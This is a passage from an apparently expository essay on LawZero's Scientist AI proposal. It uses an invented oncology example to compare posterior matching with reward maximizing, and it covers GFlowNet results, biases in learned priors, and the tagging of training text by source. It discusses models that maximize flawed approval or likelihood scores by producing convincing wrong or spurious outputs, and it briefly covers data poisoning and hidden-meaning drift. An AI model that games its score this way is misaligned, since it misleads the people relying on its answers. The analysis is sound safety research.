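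A's share is 48% with β = 1 and 99.5% with β = 0.1. As β grows, the share falls back toward one third, so a strong enough penalty preserves most of the original posterior, but only by making the approval training ineffective. The penalty also doesn't separate deserved approval from undeserved. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. In the experiments it cites, the penalties increased the measured reward for a given amount of drift, but not the reward that the developers wanted.

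This example also shows why a posterior-matched system can't safely go through ordinary assistant training later. The oncologists might ask for clearer and more helpful answers, and the developer might respond by training the system on a few weeks of ratings. The earlier training would not protect against the effects of this, because a new objective would have replaced the old one.

Trajectory balance can also do the approval training. If R(x) in the loss is set to reference(x) × e<sup>r(x)/β</sup>, the loss is zero only at the approval optimum. Whitammer and colleagues prove that minimizing their loss is equivalent to minimizing a KL divergence when a network learns only from trajectories it has just generated. A posterior-matching system and a chat assistant could therefore run the same training code on the same network and differ only in the function that computes the score.

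Korbak and colleagues argue that aligning a model involves choosing a target distribution and then approximating it, and that developers can fail at either step. Developers who choose approval as the target fail at the first step, and a better approximation makes the problem worse, since a more powerful network would only produce A at a rate closer to 79%. The protection that Bengio and LawZero promise comes from choosing a score that doesn't depend on readers' reactions, and keeping it that way.

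### Matching and maximizing

Matching still makes a difference, because a system that only maximizes its score puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even when the score is perfect and training explores every possibility, since any probability on a lower-scoring output lowers the average score. They cite studies that found less fluent and less varied text after such training in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation.

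For the three scores so far, theory A's share of the outputs would be:

| Score | Training matches the score | Training maximizes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior × likelihood | 33% | 0% |
| Readers' approval | 75% | 100% |
| Posterior × e<sup>approval/0.3</sup> | 79% | 100% |

With the right score, maximizing always produces the more probable theory, so the oncologists would never hear of A, which has one chance in three of being true. If A implied that a planned drug combination was dangerous, they would want to know. Bengio and colleagues make this argument for safety in the 2025 paper, where they say that when two good explanations disagree about harm, the system should average over both.

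Matching limits the damage from a flawed score. In the earlier example, half the theories were right and received a reward of 1. The wrong ones received nothing, except for the 1% of them that were convincing and received 5. A system that maximized reward would produce only those convincing wrong theories. One that sampled theories in proportion to that reward would produce them just under 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues recommend GFlowNets for similar reasons when the score is an imperfect stand-in for what researchers want. In the molecule work, a GFlowNet found many more distinct high-scoring molecules than a reward-maximizing method or a Markov chain, though it didn't always find the highest scorer.

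This benefit is fragile because it depends on how steeply the score rises. Matching e<sup>2r</sup> instead of r is almost the same as maximizing in practice, and it brings back the earlier result, in which nearly all the outputs were convincing and wrong.

Recent work on language models uses steep scores of this kind. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied trajectory balance to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which wrote solutions of up to about 8,000 tokens. The target was the reference model's probability times e<sup>βr</sup>, where the reward r depended on the outcome of the attempt. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. PPO did better than FlowRL on one of the six benchmarks, and both PPO and GRPO did better on another.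 The smaller model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, about three points above the best alternative.

Zhu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how varied the solutions were, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. In one example, the GRPO model applied the same inequality three times and got stuck, while the FlowRL model tried a different simplification and solved the problem. This variety would be valuable in science, because a system that keeps returning to one approach will miss other kinds of explanations.

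However, the FlowRL target gives bad answers very little weight relative to good ones. It rescales rewards among answers to the same question, then multiplies them by 15. Suppose half the answers to a question are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rescaling turns these rewards into 1 and −1. The target then multiplies a right answer's weight relative to a wrong one's by e<sup>30</sup>, about ten trillion. This is fine when the reward reliably identifies right answers, and the remaining variety is among those answers. If the reward were readers' approval of A and B, the same settings would produce A practically every time. The rescaling would also hide how much readers preferred A.

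The comparison with PPO and GRPO is not a clean contrast between matching and maximizing. The GRPO objective given by Zhu and colleagues includes a penalty for drift, which by Korbak and colleagues' argument already turns maximizing into a kind of matching. FlowRL also departs from exact matching. Because long answers made training unstable, the team divided the log-probabilities by the length of the answer. When this modified loss is zero, the reward's effect grows with answer length, which was not true of the original target. Without another adjustment, which corrects for training on slightly outdated samples, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

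FlowRL is good evidence that developers can train large language models with this type of loss, and that doing so can improve both accuracy and variety. The experiments did not measure how far the model was from its target distribution, so they are not evidence that such a model reaches it.

### Accuracy on posteriors that researchers can compute

For very small problems, researchers can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with what the neural network learned. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* for Bayesian networks, which are loop-free diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. Each diagram is a small theory of how a system works. The doctoral thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) calls such diagrams an ideal fit for the method because a neural network can build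 them one arrow at a time.

Each diagram's score was its prior times its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all the strengths its arrows might have. With five variables there are 29,281 possible diagrams, few enough for a computer to score them all. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 data points from a random diagram, trained a GFlowNet, and repeated this with 20 different diagrams. They compared the sampler with the exact posterior on three questions: whether there is an arrow from one variable to another, whether there is a path of arrows between them, and whether one variable belongs to the set that shields the other from the rest of the diagram. On all three, the sampler's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones.

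This is the most direct test of the theorem, and the result is encouraging. But correlation can miss systematic errors. A sampler that pulled every probability halfway toward 50% would be badly underconfident, yet its answers would still correlate perfectly with the exact ones. The test also compared the probabilities of features of diagrams, so it could miss errors in the probabilities of individual diagrams that cancel out.

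With more than five variables, the researchers could no longer list every diagram, so for 20 variables they compared the samples with the diagram that had generated the data. They used 25 simulated datasets of 100 observations each. The GFlowNet was competitive with Markov chain methods and other approximations. But a sampler can do well on this test without matching the posterior, because with only 100 observations the true diagram may not be the most probable one.

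Deleu and colleagues then tested the methods on real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. They used a 17-arrow diagram inferred by earlier researchers as the reference, but warned that it may not be realistic or complete. They measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen arrow in the reference diagram than to a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With 853 passive observations, the GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none did much better than guessing.

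With 5,400 observations, including some from experiments that disturbed particular proteins, the GFlowNet scored 0.700 and a Markov chain method scored 0.665. Earlier researchers had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow for this dataset, and those probabilities scored 0.816. The GFlowNet therefore lost more than a third of the exact posterior's advantage over guessing. A system with no incentive to persuade anyone could still miss much of what could be inferred from the data.

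Passive data often can't show which way a causal arrow points. If two quantities always rise and fall together, "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" may fit equally well, as Jain and colleagues note, and many standard methods then pick one arbitrarily. On the protein data, the GFlowNet produced several different diagrams from such equivalent sets rather than a single representative. A system trained for approval would have had an incentive to choose whichever direction people found more natural.

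Deleu and colleagues also reported that their method may run into limitations as the dataset grows, which could be a problem for anyone with twenty years of trial records. These results date from 2022 and involve diagrams much smaller than a scientific theory.

Most current systems for automated science don't attempt this kind of matching. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), they judge hypotheses by heuristics or experimental scores and don't track how probable each rival is. The paper introduces a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld to test how well language models can track these probabilities. Software can compute the correct posterior there, and the test measures the KL divergence between that posterior and the language model's. Researchers can't yet do the same for the oncologists' prose theories, because nobody can list all the rivals and score them.

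## Priors learned from human writing

In the running example, theory A took 10 bits to write and theory B took 12. Those lengths came from a compact language made for describing such mechanisms, and nobody has built one for most scientific questions. Developers who want a prior over theories in ordinary prose can more easily use the probability that a language model trained on human text assigns to each theory. This requires no ratings, but the prior then depends on how people write, so it can favour a convincing theory before anyone has read it.

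### Two ways of counting bits

A language model works through a text from left to right and assigns a probability to each next word. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. In the most efficient code based on the model's predictions, a word or text with probability p takes up −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. For example, a word with a probability of one half takes up 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes up 10.

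A language-model prior is therefore also a description-length prior, with the same form, 2<sup>−L</sup>, where L is the description length in bits. The designers of a fixed language decide how many bits each symbol takes before they see any of the theories. In a language model, training on human text sets the lengths, so whatever people often write gets a short description.

A prior learned from human writing favors familiar ideas. Suppose writers have blamed drug resistance on a single gene eight times as often as on absorption and clearance together. A model that has learned their habits will give the single-gene explanation eight times the prior probability of the other, an advantage of 3 bits. The prior also favors fluent prose, because people rarely write clumsy sentences and the model therefore gives them low probabilities.

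A well-known theory has a further advantage because the model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than to theories. A well-known theory usually has a standard phrasing that carries most of its probability. An obscure one might have eight equally likely phrasings, so each scores 3 bits lower than the theory as a whole would. Adding up the probabilities of all the phrasings would correct this, but a long theory has too many to list.

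Suppose some mix of these reasons makes the learned prior favour A's wording by 3 bits more than the compact language did. A's prior is then 32 times B's instead of 4 times. The twenty years of trial records still favour B by 8 to 1, so A ends up four times as probable as B, and its share of their combined probability rises from 33% to 80%. The extra 3 bits are a factor of 8, which exactly cancels the evidence from the trial records. A round of approval training had almost the same effect in the earlier example, but it needed raters.

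In prose, 3 bits is a tiny amount. It is only 0.003 bits per word in a two-page theory of 1,000 words, and a single choice between two synonyms can change the total by 3 bits. Language models typically need a few bits for each word, so a theory 100 words longer than its rival would start out hundreds of bits less probable, and the trial records would hardly matter.

But some of A's advantage may be justified. Human writing contains a lot of knowledge about biology, and if single-gene resistance is common for drugs of this kind, a good prior should favour A. Suppose 2 of the 3 bits reflect that knowledge and 1 reflects writers' preference for single-gene stories. The right posterior for A would then be 67%, but the system would still give 80%. The language model supplies only the total, so developers can't tell how many of the bits reflect knowledge.

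### A language model as both prior and likelihood

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained samplers to match posteriors of this kind. The team included Bengio and Whitammer. They treated a language model's reasoning as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps to explain what is observed. Given a question X and an answer Y, they wanted the chain of reasoning Z that connects the two. In one of their illustrations, X is that a cat was hungry, Y is that it is now sleepy and no longer hungry, and Z is that it ate a mouse. The posterior over chains is

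p(Z | X, Y) = p<sub>LM</sub>(XZY) / Σ<sub>Z′</sub> p<sub>LM</sub>(XZ′Y)

where p<sub>LM</sub>(XZY) is the probability that the language model gives to the three texts written one after another. Apart from the probability of X, which is the same for every chain, this is a prior for Z (how probable the chain is after the question) times a likelihood for Y (how probable the answer is after the question and the chain). The same language model supplies both.

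A model that writes from left to right has to choose Z before it reaches Y, so it can't sample from this posterior directly. As with theories, there are too many possibilities to add up, so Hu and colleagues used the top of the fraction as the score for a GFlowNet. The sampler started as a copy of the language model, and they trained it with a variant of trajectory balance that also compares parts of a route.

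The researchers first tried GFlowNet training on a task with a known target, asking a model with 6 billion parameters for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before training, its answers were far from evenly spread, perhaps because some numbers, such as those starting with 1, are more common in human text. PPO, the reward-maximizing method, taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training toward an even spread reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the target from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

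Two of the other tasks had right answers. In one, the model had to decide whether a movie review stated facts or expressed an opinion. The sampler wrote ten reasons, the language model gave an answer after each, and the majority answer was used. In the other, the model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that could handle only two at a time. Training used problems with three or four numbers, and problems with five tested whether the method also worked on longer ones.

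| Accuracy | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 69.1% | – | 81.1% |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 89.7% | – | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

These gains were large where examples were scarce, but on the reviews they had disappeared by 50 examples. Adding supervised fine-tuning after the GFlowNet training raised accuracy on the reviews to 75.2% with 10 examples but lowered it to 78.7% with 20. In principle, this step updates the language model on reasons the sampler has produced. If developers repeated the cycle and took each new prior from the updated model, the kinds of explanation to which it already assigned high probability could become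 more probable each time.

The remaining tasks used ordinary writing. The sampler filled in the fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, and its sentences were closer to the originals than those from supervised fine-tuning (0.184 against 0.094 on a standard similarity measure). Human writing habits are the right target here because the task is to predict what the writer would have written.

When generating continuations of a passage, Hu and colleagues raised the language model's probabilities to a power greater than one to favor likely sentences. The sampler then found more probable sentences than the usual search methods, and its sentences were more varied than those from the best of these methods. But squaring the probabilities also doubles a 3-bit advantage to 6 bits. Squaring the posterior that gives A 80% would raise A's share to 94%.

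### How human style enters the score

PPO's failure at arithmetic shows most clearly how a learned prior can go wrong. Its outputs scored highly, but their reasoning was spurious and didn't use the calculator properly. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model that supplied the score, which couldn't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The score came from the model's own probabilities, not human ratings. Those probabilities were high for worthless text, and PPO learned to produce that text because it maximizes the score. GFlowNet training did far better, since matching a flawed score does less damage than maximizing it, but the score was still wrong for some chains of reasoning.

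Style can affect the likelihood as well as the prior, because the language model only gives the probability that the text of the results would follow the text of the theory. A theory that merely restates the results gains no advantage, because it makes them nearly certain but has a prior probability about as low as theirs.

A vague and familiar theory might gain more. "Resistance has many causes and varies between patients" takes few bits to encode, and almost any table of results reads naturally after it. A theory written as a program would have to give each record a definite probability, and a vague program would spread its probability over so many possible records that the actual ones would get very little.

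In the random-number test, training removed nearly all of the skew the network had learned from human writing, because the target, an even spread, did not come from the language model. In the reasoning tasks, the language model supplied the target, so perfect training would have preserved its human habits. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, and that it does not address problems such as miscalibration.

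Later projects added checks from outside the language model, such as the proof checker in *Proof Flow* and the steep reward for successful answers in *FlowRL*. A steep enough reward makes right answers more likely than wrong ones, almost regardless of how they are written. But when two answers earn the same reward, how often each appears still depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the only reward came from the oncologists' future trial, A and B would earn the same reward for three years, and the learned prior alone would determine how often each appeared.

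### How neutral is description length?

Using a fixed formal language avoids the preference for fluent prose. Rewriting A in livelier sentences changes its probability under a language model but not the length of its formal description. Choosing which formal language to use remains a problem.

A standard result in the theory of description length limits how much the choice can matter. For any two general-purpose languages,

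L<sub>1</sub>(x) ≤ L<sub>2</sub>(x) + c

where L<sub>1</sub>(x) and L<sub>2</sub>(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in each language, and c is the length of a translator, a program in language 1 that can run descriptions written in language 2. The constant c is the same for every x. If switching languages lengthened every theory by exactly c, the posterior would not change, because the extra factor would cancel when the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one. But c is only an upper limit. One theory's length can change by that much while its rival's stays the same.

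Suppose geneticists design a language with a short symbol for "a single gene causes it", and pharmacologists design one with a short symbol for poor absorption combined with fast clearance. With the same trial records, the results would be:

| Language | Length of A | Length of B | A's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original compact language | 10 bits | 12 bits | 33% |
| Geneticists' language | 7 bits | 12 bits | 80% |
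| Pharmacologists' language | 10 bits | 9 bits | 6% |

The geneticists' language has the same effect as the learned prior, although nobody consulted a language model or a rater.

With enough data, the choice of language stops mattering. If each new patient's record favours B by an average of 0.1 bits, 30 more patients will cancel a 3-bit bias against B. But a translator of ordinary size would allow a bias of 1,000 bits, which would take 10,000 patients to cancel. The oncologists' twenty years of records favour B by only 3 bits in total, so the choice of language can outweigh all of those records. If two theories predict the same observations, no amount of data can correct the prior.

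People also choose which ideas a language can express briefly. In everyday languages, common words tend to be shorter than rare ones, a pattern the linguist George Zipf documented in the 1930s. "Gene" has four letters, while most people would need a sentence to describe theory B. Similarly, programmers write ready-made functions for the operations they often need. A prior that counts bits in such a language gives an advantage to ideas people already use, even when nobody intends it.

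This can be reasonable, because people tend to keep short names for concepts that have been useful, and the concept of a gene has explained a great deal. But chemists also had a short name for phlogiston, a substance they once believed escaped from burning materials. A language reflects which ideas people adopted, and people adopt ideas partly because they are true and partly because they are appealing.

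Even so, a fixed language makes the problem easier to see. Developers can publish it, critics can propose another, and anyone can recompute the posterior. If A's probability moves from 33% to 80% when the language changes, the oncologists learn that the trial records don't settle the question. Swapping one language model for another is a weaker check, because most were trained on much the same text.

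### Simplicity and people's taste

A prior that favours short theories may also coincide with what people find convincing. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studied this in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), using four experiments on invented alien diseases. Participants learned that an alien had two symptoms, which could be explained by one disease that caused both or by two diseases that caused one each. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying. Lombrozo counted the explanation with fewer causes as simpler.

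With no information about how common the diseases were, people strongly preferred the single disease. That is reasonable, since two independent illnesses in the same patient are usually rarer than one. In the more informative experiments, the simpler explanation was less probable. As an invented example, suppose 10 in 1,000 aliens have the single disease and 200 in 1,000 have each of the other two. If those two occur independently, 40 in 1,000 aliens have both, so the pair is four times as likely as the single disease.

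Lombrozo found that participants needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured the two-disease explanation. Some of those who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was. Participants stopped preferring the simpler explanation when the information about probability clearly favoured the more complex one.

The oncologists' theories have the same structure, and B's extra length already lowers its prior. Readers who share the preference Lombrozo found would discount B again for having two causes, so they would count A's simplicity twice. Under a description-length prior, A's simplicity counts only once, unless someone also trains the system on those readers' approval. A prior learned from their writing could include the second discount, because they would write down the single-cause explanation more often than the evidence warranted.

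Taste can also favor explanations with a longer description length, as Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues showed in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They wrote good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings, where the bad ones mostly restated the finding. They then made a second version of each by adding a logically irrelevant remark about brain scans or brain regions. Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to +3. The participants were 81 people with no training in the subject, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience course, and 48 experts.

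All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the untrained participants and the students also gave higher ratings to explanations that included the irrelevant neuroscience. The effect was strongest for bad explanations, which untrained participants rated at roughly −0.7 without the neuroscience and slightly above zero with it. The experts did not rate bad explanations higher when they included the neuroscience, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it.

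A description-length prior would penalize these additions heavily. An irrelevant remark that takes 20 bits to write makes a theory about a million times less probable without improving its fit with the data. A language-model prior would also penalize the remark if it used the probability of the whole text, since every extra word lowers that probability. But if developers scored theories by their average bits per word, so as not to penalize long ones, padding could improve a theory's score. Adding ten predictable words at 2 bits each to a 20-word explanation at 5 bits per word would lower the average from 5 bits to 4. Weisberg's untrained participants also rated padded explanations higher.

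Human taste and a simplicity prior therefore agree on the number of causes but differ on irrelevant detail. Neither experiment used new scientific theories, and the alien diseases were designed so that participants couldn't draw on prior knowledge. The neuroscience study is more encouraging for the oncologists, because expertise removed the effect. But those experts could see that the extra information was irrelevant, which readers of a new theory often can't do.

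### LawZero's answer: a neutral prior and a fresh start

LawZero's design avoids the most direct way for human writing style to influence the prior. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call for a broad prior that is "epistemically neutral", such as one that favours short descriptions of causal models. A causal model here is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others. The prior therefore applies to the mechanism rather than to prose about it, so a gripping account of theory A would have no advantage over a dull one.

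Bengio and colleagues allow causal models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, so that every known scientific theory has some description. The prior therefore doesn't rule out B, but the paper doesn't specify a language that would determine whether describing B takes 9 bits or 12.

The paper's formal test of neutrality doesn't settle this either. The test requires the Predictor to treat futures alike when future events are shuffled in any way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The exact posterior passes, but according to the paper, this makes it neutral only to the extent that the prior is even. The shuffles also leave the causal models fixed, so the test never swaps A with B. A system can therefore show no preference between two equally probable futures and still give A an undeserved 3 bits.

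LawZero's other safeguard is to train the Predictor from scratch. The Predictor's guarantees assume a network that has only seen data in which ordinary human claims are labelled as claims, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned from raw text. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would still learn everything needed to predict the next word of a human text, using the same architectures, data and computing power as current language models. They expect this knowledge to stay with statements about what people say, separate from statements about what is true. They describe this as a requirement for a future system and have not tested it.

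If the training objective has a single optimum, the network should in theory reach it whether or not it starts from a pretrained model, and in the random-number test it came very close. But that task had only about 100 possible outputs, so training could cover all of them. Training on theories covers only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and the network may keep its initial biases on the rest. A network trained from scratch will also make errors there, but it won't start with a bias toward theories that people like to write.

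LawZero's shorter-term plan, announced in 2025, is to fine-tune an existing frontier language model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and to use the result as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions could cause harm. The appeal is speed, since training a frontier-scale network from scratch is expensive and the method is unproven. The longer-term plan is still to train from scratch, partly to avoid learning to imitate people.

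How much the shortcut loses depends mainly on how the score is computed. If developers fine-tune a language model toward a prior and likelihood computed separately, as in the random-number test, further training should reduce the biases it started with. If the language model also supplies the prior or the likelihood, as in the reasoning tasks of Hu and colleagues, its biases are part of the target, so more training won't remove them. A guardrail built this way might underestimate a danger because the harmful mechanism is unfamiliar or awkward to describe.

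The 2026 paper contains no experiments on either route. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model with their objective and labelled data could provide evidence about the design's safety and accuracy. They also propose checking whether a Predictor's answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated. The oncologists could do this by writing theory A in several styles and comparing the probabilities. If a plain version got 33% and a polished one 80%, the wording would have raised the odds about eightfold, or 3 bits. The check would miss a preference for single-gene theories themselves, because every paraphrase would still describe one.

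## Human-written claims treated as evidence

People wrote most of the data, and a neutral prior doesn't protect the system if the data lean toward theory A. Suppose nearly every review article on the drug endorses A. A system that took those sentences as facts would conclude that A is true, even though nobody had rated its answers. LawZero's remedy is to record only that the authors endorsed A, so the system has to infer how probable A is from these endorsements and the rest of the data.

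### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues call this conversion "epistemic contextualization". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called it a "truthification pipeline" because it turns ordinary training text into statements that are all true. For example, it would turn "A single gene causes the resistance", which may be false, into "Dr. Ruiz wrote in a 2019 review that a single gene causes the resistance", which is true as long as she wrote it.

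The procedure has four steps:

1. Software turns the raw text into statements that are either true or false. "Red is the best color" is neither, so it becomes a report that a certain person said it.
2. The software marks each statement as a factual record or a communication act. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. A communication act reports that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Most ordinary text falls into this category by default.
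3. The Predictor trains only on these records. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed X, the training procedure must include "X is true" among the possible causes of the claim.
4. Users ask their questions in factual syntax, the format of the measurements and proofs. They ask whether X is true instead of whether somebody would say it.

In the oncologists' archive, a scan showing that a tumour grew by 4 millimetres would be a factual record. A reviewer's sentence that "a single gene offers the most compelling account of resistance" would be a communication act. The system would treat the praise as part of what the reviewer said and have to judge the claim about the gene separately. Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, a 2025 document in which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the society made this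 claim, but the claim would probably get a negligible posterior because it conflicts with most of the other data.

The sorting is a judgment, and it matters because conditioning on a factual record gives that record a probability of 1. If the software filed "a single gene causes the resistance" as a fact, no trial could lower A's probability again. The published descriptions don't fully rule this out. Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories as communication acts, and in the talk Bengio put even the claims in scientific papers in that category. But under the 2026 paper, designers can also give some scientific statements a factual meaning, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement.

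Treating a theory as fact because a field regards it as settled is risky. The theory may later turn out to be wrong, and a convincing theory is more likely to be regarded as settled than a dull one with the same evidence. Strict sorting avoids this risk but leaves few factual records outside mathematics and measurement. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional sorting errors and propose data-quality checks, with more uncertainty or abstention where safety is at stake. But a check for suspicious records would be unlikely to flag a claim that almost everyone in the field accepts.

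### From a claim to its truth

Suppose specialists find A appealing. If A is true, a specialist who writes about the drug endorses A 90% of the time. If B is true, she still endorses A 60% of the time, because it makes a better story. Her endorsement is then 1.5 times as probable under A as under B. The trial records had left A with a posterior of one third, and Bayes' rule gives its new probability after Dr. Ruiz's review:

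P(A | she endorsed A) = (0.9 × 1/3) / (0.9 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.3 / 0.7 = 43%

The calculation already allows for A's appeal. If specialists endorsed A 90% of the time whichever theory was true, a review would leave the probability of A at 33%. An endorsement of B is much stronger evidence than an endorsement of A, because a specialist would endorse B 40% of the time if B were true and only 10% of the time if A were. It would lower the probability of A from 33% to 11%. A system that understood the specialists' taste would therefore give extra weight to their unfashionable conclusions.

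In the same example, A has a 43% probability of being true after Dr. Ruiz's review, but the probability that the next specialist will endorse A is 73%. An ordinary language model learns from reviews to answer 73%. Bengio expects the Predictor to answer 73% too if a user asks in the syntax of communication acts whether the specialist will endorse A, but 43% if the user asks in factual syntax whether A is true.

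A network needs practice before it can answer the factual question, and most fields contain few factual records to practise on. Requiring "X is true" as a possible cause is meant to supply this practice. Each time the Predictor estimates how probable it is that Dr. Ruiz would endorse A, it must also estimate how probable A is, and training adjusts both estimates together. (The Explainer can propose other causes, such as her intentions.)

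But no record defines "A is true" for the network. This is part of a known problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get a network to report what it has inferred about things nobody labelled in its training data. The variable named "A is true" might gradually come to stand for something else that also helps to predict what specialists write, such as "specialists accept A". Bengio named this kind of drift when asked which part of his plan would be hardest. He has arguments that it shouldn't happen but said he couldn't completely rule it out.

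The 2026 paper's main argument against variables with hidden meanings is that the same words appear in many places. "The liver clears the drug quickly" also has paraphrases, translations, logical consequences and contradictions, and some of these are measurements. A variable with a hidden meaning would have to fit all of them, and the network would need extra bits to keep that meaning apart from the ordinary one. This seems convincing for clearance rates, since blood tests would soon expose a variable that merely tracked opinion. It is weaker for a theory whose consequences nobody has measured, because "A is true" and "specialists accept A" may then predict almost the same records.

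Bengio suggested evaluations that compare the meaning of these variables with the meaning an ordinary language model would give them. That could catch a variable whose meaning had drifted far from normal usage. But an ordinary model learned the words from the same specialists, so the comparison could miss a variable that tracks whether specialists accept a claim instead of whether it is true.

### Ten sources or one

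Suppose ten reviews endorse A, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the ten reviewers reached their conclusions independently, the ratios multiply to 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. This raises the odds of A from 1 to 2 to about 29 to 1, a probability of 97%. If nine of the reviewers just repeated Dr. Ruiz, the ten reviews contain only one piece of evidence, and A stays at 43%.

| Independent origins among the ten reviews | A's posterior |
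|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 97% |

Twenty years of trial records favour B by 8 to 1. Ten mildly informative opinions outweigh them by a factor of seven if the system counts the opinions as independent. Labelling the reviews as communication acts doesn't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues say that their procedure stops the Predictor from treating "socially repeated claims" as facts, and it does stop any single claim from getting a probability of 1. But the system can still become nearly certain of a popular error by counting the same weak evidence many times.

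An exact posterior would handle copying correctly if its prior allowed for it, because "nine authors copied the tenth" is a valid causal explanation of the ten reviews. Metadata would help the system find that explanation by showing who wrote first. Shared errors would help too, since ten reviews that all give the same wrong dose almost certainly have a common origin. Copying is harder to detect without such traces. Ten specialists who learned from the same textbook may each examine the question sincerely, write in their own words, and still repeat one person's mistake.

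Small errors in judging the sources also add up. Suppose the endorsements carry no information, so the correct ratio is 1, but the network has learned a ratio of 1.1. One review would move A only from 33% to 35%, but a hundred reviews would move it above 99.9% if the network treated them as independent. The system therefore needs to judge popular theories more accurately than obscure ones, because it has more opportunities to repeat the error.

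This also limits what a user can conclude from a confident answer. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, the system's confident answers in factual syntax can be trusted, though it may fail to report something it could have worked out. For uncertain matters, he would ask whether the posterior probability lies within a certain range, which has a definite answer. The system could correctly answer that A's posterior is between 95% and 99%. But if the prior treats copied reviews as independent, the 97% is correctly calculated from a wrong assumption, and more computing power won't change it.

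Someone could also plant repeated claims. Bengio and colleagues expect their format to give partial protection against this data poisoning, because a planted page would show only that some source made a claim. They accept that it doesn't rule out attacks on the sorting software or on the training data as a whole. A thousand pages planted each under a different invented name would be dependent sources, and the system would have to recognize their common origin to discount them.

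### Why facts are supposed to win

The hope that the system will find the right explanation for what people say depends on the 2026 paper's assumption of factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10). Under this assumption, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior probability will typically give a central explanatory role to facts about the world other than who said what.

Bengio and colleagues support this by arguing that people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world, and their statements come from their beliefs. A model that includes the underlying fact should therefore make the observed statements more probable than a model that leaves them unexplained. Facts also constrain one another, so accepting one affects many other records. By contrast, when two people contradict each other, it is still true that each of them said what they said.

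One fact can also explain many statements. Suppose a drug's poor solubility in water explains a chemist's notes, a warning in the package leaflet, a patent for a special coating and a pharmacist's complaint. If describing each statement separately takes 10 bits, the four take 40. If stating the fact takes 15 bits and each statement then takes 2 more, the total is 23. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, the explanation with the shared fact starts out about 131,000 times more probable than the four separate descriptions.

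This is a good argument for preferring common causes, but truth isn't the only common cause of what people say. A preference among specialists for single-gene stories can also explain many reviews at once, including reviews of other drugs. So can their all having trained with the same three professors. Both are facts about the world rather than communication acts, so the assumption could be correct even if one of them, rather than the truth of A, explained the ten reviews.

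A system that considers both explanations may not be able to tell which is right. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance that specialists respond to the truth as described earlier, endorsing A 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, and a 50% chance that they endorse A 90% of the time either way because they like the story. Ten independent endorsements raise the probability of A to 50% instead of 97%. More reviews will leave it there if specialists keep endorsing A 90% of the time, because "A is true" and "A is a good story" predict those reviews equally well.

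The result then depends on how probable the good-story explanation was to begin with:

| Prior probability that specialists endorse A regardless of the truth | A's posterior after ten endorsements |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 36% |

Evidence from earlier drugs can settle the matter, though more reviews of this drug can't. The system could look at cases where specialists favoured a single gene and later measurements revealed the cause. Their reviews deserve more weight if the specialists were usually right, and almost none if they endorsed single genes just as often when the cause lay elsewhere. The assumption is therefore most plausible in fields where measurements regularly test specialists' opinions, because elsewhere the system has little evidence of how reliable the specialists are.

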